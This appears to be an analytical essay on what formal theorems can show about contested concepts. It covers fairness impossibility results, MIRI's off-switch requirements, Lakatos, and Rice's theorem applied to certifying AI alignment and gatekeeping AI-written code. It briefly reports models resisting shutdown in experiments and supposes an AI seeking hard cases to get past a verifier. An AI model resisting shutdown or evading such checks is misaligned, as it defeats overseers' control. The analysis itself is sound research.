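This conflict is harder to resolve than Arrow's in one respect, because comparing strengths of preference between people doesn't help. The example already assumes that everyone's welfare is measurable on one scale. Restricting the domain does help a great deal. A system that assigns hospital beds to existing patients never has to choose between populations of different sizes, so it can use a weighted sum without contradiction.

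One can also deny one of the judgments. In 2021, a group of 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement that a theory of population ethics can be acceptable even if it implies that a future like Q is better than one like P. They disagreed about which theory is right.

Eckersley's remedy also has a limit. A planner that has to choose between policies leading to P, P+ and Q will bring about one of them, however uncertain it is, and whichever it picks, someone can point to an alternative that seems better. A rule-bound government department or a human minister would be in the same position. The case for uncertainty is therefore that it gives a system a reason to ask people before acting when the judgments conflict, as it does for the robot in the off-switch game.

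## Whether formal theorems can clarify a contested concept

The theorems on risk scores, shutdown and voting all start by turning an informal concept into formal conditions. Some critics doubt that this teaches us much when people disagree about what the concept means. The best-known version of this criticism is in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019).

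### The formalism trap

Selbst and colleagues describe five traps for computer scientists who work on fairness. One is the formalism trap, the mistake of supposing that a mathematical definition captures everything a social concept means. They argue that we can't choose between conflicting definitions by mathematics alone, and that perhaps no mathematical definition of fairness is adequate.

Which prediction error matters more depends on what happens to people afterward, and the formulas for the error rates don't include that. If hiring software wrongly passes a weak candidate, the employer does a little extra work, but a wrong rejection may end a good candidate's chances. In a criminal court, the worse mistake may be a false alarm that keeps someone in jail.

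On the second point, they say that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable. It is procedural because firing someone for their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. It is contextual because only the setting and culture determine which distinctions between people are wrong. It is contestable because courts, legislatures and campaigners keep changing what counts as fair, so anyone who builds one definition into software takes a side.

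The procedural argument works against criteria that only compare predictions with outcomes, but it is weaker against formal definitions in general. Counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction in a different group, is an attempt to formalize the idea behind the firing example. Context doesn't rule out formal definitions either, since people can use different ones in different settings. Selbst and colleagues agree that avoiding the trap doesn't require rejecting mathematics, and suggest asking which group's problem each definition solves.

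The objection from contestability is harder to answer, because no proof can show that a community ought to care more about one error than another. The theorems are still informative, though. We know that the definitions in the COMPAS dispute are irreconcilable because people proved it. Without the proof, a court could reasonably have told the developers to satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions. Selbst and colleagues' first point therefore relies on the kind of theorem that their second point might seem to discredit.

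Critics of formalization also worry about how debates end. Sociologists of technology use "closure" for the point at which the people involved treat a problem as solved, sometimes because somebody has redefined it to fit an available solution. A developer who equalizes two error rates and then calls the system fair has redefined fairness in this way. An impossibility theorem makes the developer's claim harder to defend, because it shows which other demands the system fails. But a developer can also misuse the theorem by announcing that fairness is impossible and then choosing whichever criterion is cheapest to meet.

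Another of the five traps is to model too little of the system. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 27 percent of non-reoffenders in each of two groups, and a judge releases half of the flagged people in one group and none in the other. The tool has equal false positive rates, but the court detains about 13 percent of non-reoffenders in one group and 27 percent in the other. Analysing the court's decisions instead of the score corrects this mistake but doesn't remove the conflict between the criteria, since Chouldechova's identity also applies to the judge's decisions.

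### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has offered a defense of formal work that doesn't depend on theorems settling anything. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", which he explained as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example is infinity. As a child he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. Georg Cantor resolved the puzzle in the nineteenth century by defining two infinite collections as the same size when their members can be paired off. The numbers 1, 2, 3, … pair off with 9, 10, 11, …, so adding eight numbers to the second collection leaves its size unchanged. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. Removing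 9, 10, 11, … from 1, 2, 3, … leaves eight numbers, while removing every number leaves none. The definition shows that he was wrong to assume every quantity can be subtracted.

Soares also lists remarks people made about dangerous AI in 1998 that now sound confused to him, such as the claim that we could just unplug it. In 2015, he and his colleagues published their failed attempts to write a utility function for an agent that people could switch off. The attempts revealed several separate requirements that the remark leaves out. The agent must not resist the button, for example, or get people to press it, and it must keep the button in working order.

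This seems to be a real gain in understanding, and it doesn't depend on whether future AI systems maximize expected utility. Anyone designing an off switch for a capable machine can use the list of requirements.

The evidence for the wider programme is thinner. Soares conceded that people must judge its success mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He cites Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism James Clerk Maxwell later put into equations, and Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus long before anyone formalized it. Formalization succeeded in both cases, so they can't show how often it does. Faraday and Maxwell could also test their ideas against experiments, whereas people who formalize alignment mostly have only intuitions.

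Soares also concludes that he is confused about "optimization" and "aiming", because he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense if asked to explain them. That doesn't always follow, since most people can't define "game" and still use the word without trouble. An imprecise concept causes confusion when it is too vague for the questions we need to answer with it. Soares thinks alignment is such a case, because AI may optimize so powerfully that a small mistake in aiming it would matter a great deal.

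### Proofs, counterexamples and definitions

In *Proofs and Refutations*, from the 1960s, the philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a more detailed account of how a failed proof can improve a concept. His main example is Leonhard Euler's claim that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. He removed one face and stretched the rest flat. He then divided the remaining faces into triangles, which adds one edge and one face at a time and so leaves the total unchanged. Next he removed the triangles one by one from the outside, which also leaves the total unchanged, until only one was left. Its total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the face removed at the start gives 2.

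Then people found counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

Lakatos describes several responses. One, which he called monster-barring, is to deny that such objects are polyhedra. Another is to retreat to a safe class, such as polyhedra without dents or holes. A third is to look for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. Here the first step fails, because neither the hollow cube nor the frame can be stretched flat after losing a face. Making that step a condition gives a correct theorem and a new concept, the polyhedron that can be flattened in this way. The failures also follow a pattern, since each hole through a solid like the frame lowers the total by 2.

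Hedden's coin case is a counterexample to the claim that fairness requires equal error rates, as the hollow cube was to Euler's formula. A defender of the claim could exclude the case by limiting the condition to groups that matter socially, but this is monster-barring unless she writes her reason for the limit into the condition. If her reason is that false accusations do more harm to people who have already suffered injustice, the condition becomes a requirement about how harm is distributed. That requirement is clearer than the original but may no longer concern error rates.

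Lakatos's story supports deconfusion, but it applies only partly to ethics. Mathematicians could redefine "polyhedron" because the new concept led to better theorems. Excluding the hollow cube gave no one grounds for complaint, whereas a definition of fairness that excludes someone's grievance does. Counterexamples can show what a definition leaves out, but people still have to decide whether leaving it out is acceptable.

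### Theorems about the wrong model

A proof can also lead researchers to spend time on a model that doesn't deserve it. If future AI systems do not have stable preferences between lotteries, years of work on agents that violate Completeness would solve a problem in the theory of preferences but not the practical problem. The experiments on current models give some evidence for this concern. Whether some of the models resisted shutdown depended largely on how the instruction was worded, and Thornley's theorems have no premise about instructions.

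Such a mistake can last a long time. Many physicists treated the main premise of von Neumann's theorem as harmless for three decades. MIRI's record is hard to interpret. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky later felt that their past alignment research had failed, but this could mean that they chose poor models, that the problem is very hard, or that deconfusion takes longer than they had.

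Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of limits that bear on AI and found some "too specific" or dependent on unstated assumptions. Their table lists the fairness theorem and Arrow's theorem as proved, and a result on the uncontrollability of AI as proved "under degenerate conditions". It classes as open the claim that we can't build an AI system that accepts interruption, for which there are results only under limited assumptions. They still recommend such theorems as guides for research, because knowing what can't be done narrows the search.

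That recommendation is reasonable if the theorem's assumptions fit the case, which someone has to check. A proof lists assumptions to check, which an informal argument often doesn't. But the list leaves out unstated assumptions, such as the one about symmetries that Coleman and Mandula overlooked.

### Impossibility results as design specifications

Engineers often treat a limit as information about what to build. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, turns this habit into a definition. An impossibility result counts as a design specification if it meets three conditions:

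1. A designer can calculate the boundary from facts known about the system.
2. Crossing the boundary lowers performance by an amount that the result states.
3. Respecting the boundary gives the designer a rule for what to do.

Guo's main example is language models that reason step by step. In twelve older open models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, Guo estimates that reliable reasoning ends after 19 to 31 steps. For a model with a limit of 27 steps, the rule is to let it reason alone on problems of up to 27 steps, check its answers repeatedly on problems of up to 54, and hand longer ones to an external tool. The limit comes partly from fitting a curve to measurements, so it is less certain than the theorems behind it.

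Sorting, which Guo also mentions, is a simpler example. A method that sorts 1,000 items only by comparing them in pairs needs at least 8,530 comparisons for some starting orders. A programmer who finds this too slow can sort numbers by their digits instead.

Guo adds that Arrow's theorem, Rice's theorem (on what algorithms can determine about programs) and the fairness theorem have the same structure, but doesn't show it. When we try to fill in the three conditions, they fit some theorems better than others:

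| Theorem | Boundary | Cost of crossing it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The method only compares items | Extra comparisons, as a number | Use the digits |
| Fairness in risk scores | Base rates differ and prediction is imperfect | A gap in error rates, as a number | None |
| Arrow | At least three options | No number | None |
| Rice | The checker must handle every program | No number | None |

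Chouldechova's identity lets a court calculate how far apart the false positive rates must be. The court can then compare that gap with what it would lose by giving up calibration, but choosing between them requires a judgment about punishment. The digits rule is easy to accept because nobody wanted comparisons for their own sake, whereas people do want both equal error rates and calibration. The fairness theorem can be called a specification in the sense that it lists the options and what each one gives up, but it does not select one.

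### Keeping criteria that conflict

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that responsible developers should keep conflicting criteria and satisfy each one approximately, rather than choose among them. They give three reasons. First, each criterion reflects a view that some people hold, so dropping it silences them. Second, a concept such as fairness is a family of overlapping ideas, so several partial measures describe it better than one, much as several tests describe intelligence better than a single score. Third, training a model on conflicting goals can keep it from exploiting the weaknesses of any one measure.

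Their other example is political neutrality. The philosopher John Rawls thought that a state could not be neutral in its effects on people's ways of life, whatever its aims and procedures. In a 2025 study that Dai and Xiao describe, Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested ways of approximating neutrality in nine language models on 7,314 political questions. Refusing to answer scored 100 percent for safety but did poorly on usefulness. The models could be neutral to a degree, and each method involved a different tradeoff.

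The first two reasons support having many criteria, and inconsistency is only a side effect. Dai and Xiao accept this when they answer objections, and reply that a varied set of criteria will almost always contain conflicts. That seems true of fairness, but it doesn't follow that every criterion deserves a place, since some may rest on a mistake that a counterexample can expose. The evidence for the third reason concerns separate goals, not rival definitions of one concept. In one of their cases, training a medical model with a privacy safeguard lowered its accuracy on the original hospital's data by 2 percent and raised it at other hospitals by 5 percent, which shows that a second goal can help a model generalize.

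Tolerances make the conflict manageable only when base rates are close or predictions are good, and neither was true in Broward County. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, agrees with Dai and Xiao that inconsistency doesn't stop people from building useful systems, but points out that managing competing goals takes continual value judgments. Someone must decide whether the tolerance is five points or ten, and for whom. Dai and Xiao partly address this by proposing a document for each measure that states its limits and whose values it reflects or omits. Such a document would also make it harder for a developer to claim the debate is settled.

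### Whether an algorithm can certify alignment

Several recent papers apply the theory of computation to alignment, and they are a good test of what a theorem can show about a contested concept. Their main tool is Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program that does nothing counts as safe, and some other program G is unsafe. Take any program M and write a new one that first runs M silently and then does whatever G does. If M stops, the new program behaves like G and is unsafe. If M runs forever, the new program never does anything and is safe. An algorithm that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. If doing nothing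 counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of G.

Rice's theorem avoids the formalism trap because its conclusion holds for any definition of "aligned" that depends on a program's behaviour and that some programs meet and others don't. It therefore applies even when people disagree about which of these definitions is right. The fairness theorem, by contrast, matters only to people who accept its particular conditions. Rice's theorem doesn't cover definitions that depend on how a system reaches its decisions, so someone who thinks an aligned system must act for the right reasons needs a different argument.

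In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Programs must never perform a forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. In his tests, the program ran for a million steps without opening the safe, but that doesn't prove it won't do so on the next step.

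Running a program until it opens the safe therefore confirms a violation of this rule, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle also gives a short argument that every correct rulebook fails to permit some harmless program. The argument uses a program that contains a correct rulebook, searches it for permission to run itself, and opens the safe if it finds that permission. The rulebook can't permit this program, because the program would then open the safe. So the program searches forever and does no harm, but the rulebook doesn't permit it. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the rulebook.

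Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches the much stronger conclusion that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such systems are no longer general. He argues that a truly general system must be able to carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit. Whether its next version will be safe is a question about what programs do, so Rice's theorem applies again. He thinks having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be general too.

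### How wide a class anyone needs

Gabriel Melo, Paulo Castro and colleagues had answered this kind of argument in 2025. According to Gumbau Mezquita, they argue that developers can restrict themselves to finite systems that are guaranteed to halt. Undecidability doesn't apply to these systems, because anyone can in principle check every case. Developers need a method that works for the programs they intend to build, not for every possible program.

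Gumbau Mezquita replies that this restriction helps only with one fixed system at a time. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements true in every finite structure. He argues that checking a self-modifying system's present form isn't enough, because it might turn into any of infinitely many finite systems.

But a developer can limit which changes the system may make by requiring a proof that each proposed new version is safe and having a simple program check the proof. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is routine, so the checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it supervises. Rice's theorem implies that the developer will sometimes reject a safe upgrade because nobody can prove it safe, but not that an upgrade with a valid proof is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita lists such proofs among the methods of containment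 and classes them as sacrifices. He is right, so the disagreement is over how large the sacrifice is.

The gatekeeper can make a similar tradeoff. It could admit only programs that contain no instruction for opening the safe, which it can verify by reading the code. No program it admits could then open the safe, but it would turn away the Goldbach program and a harmless one that opens the safe only if 1 equals 2. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

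His simulations with 2.2 million random programs also indicate that hard cases are rare unless somebody constructs them. This is more reassuring for a company checking its own software than for one checking code from an AI system that might try to get past the gatekeeper, because such a system could look for the hard cases. Even then, the gatekeeper can reject whatever it can't verify.

Restricting the class of programs does not make checking easy. A time limit makes every rule decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. If it were much faster, a program could run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of its verdict. A language model that takes prompts of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts, so checking them all is possible in principle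 but not in practice. Großmann cites proofs that verifying even simple properties of some neural networks is computationally hard in the worst case, but notes that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

Anyone who concludes that people can't verify the alignment of AI systems must show that the systems people need belong to a class as wide as the theorem's. Gumbau Mezquita meets this requirement by defining general intelligence as the ability to compute anything and to rewrite oneself without limit. But someone could reasonably call a system general if it did all the work people do, within fixed limits on time and memory and with controlled upgrades. Anyone who relies on a restricted class must describe it, show that it includes systems worth building, and show that checking them is practical. They must also say exactly what property they are checking, which reopens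 the dispute over what "alignment" means. A rule such as never opening the safe is easy to specify, but nobody has yet written a definition that a checker could use for a rule such as never manipulating the people who hold the shutdown button.
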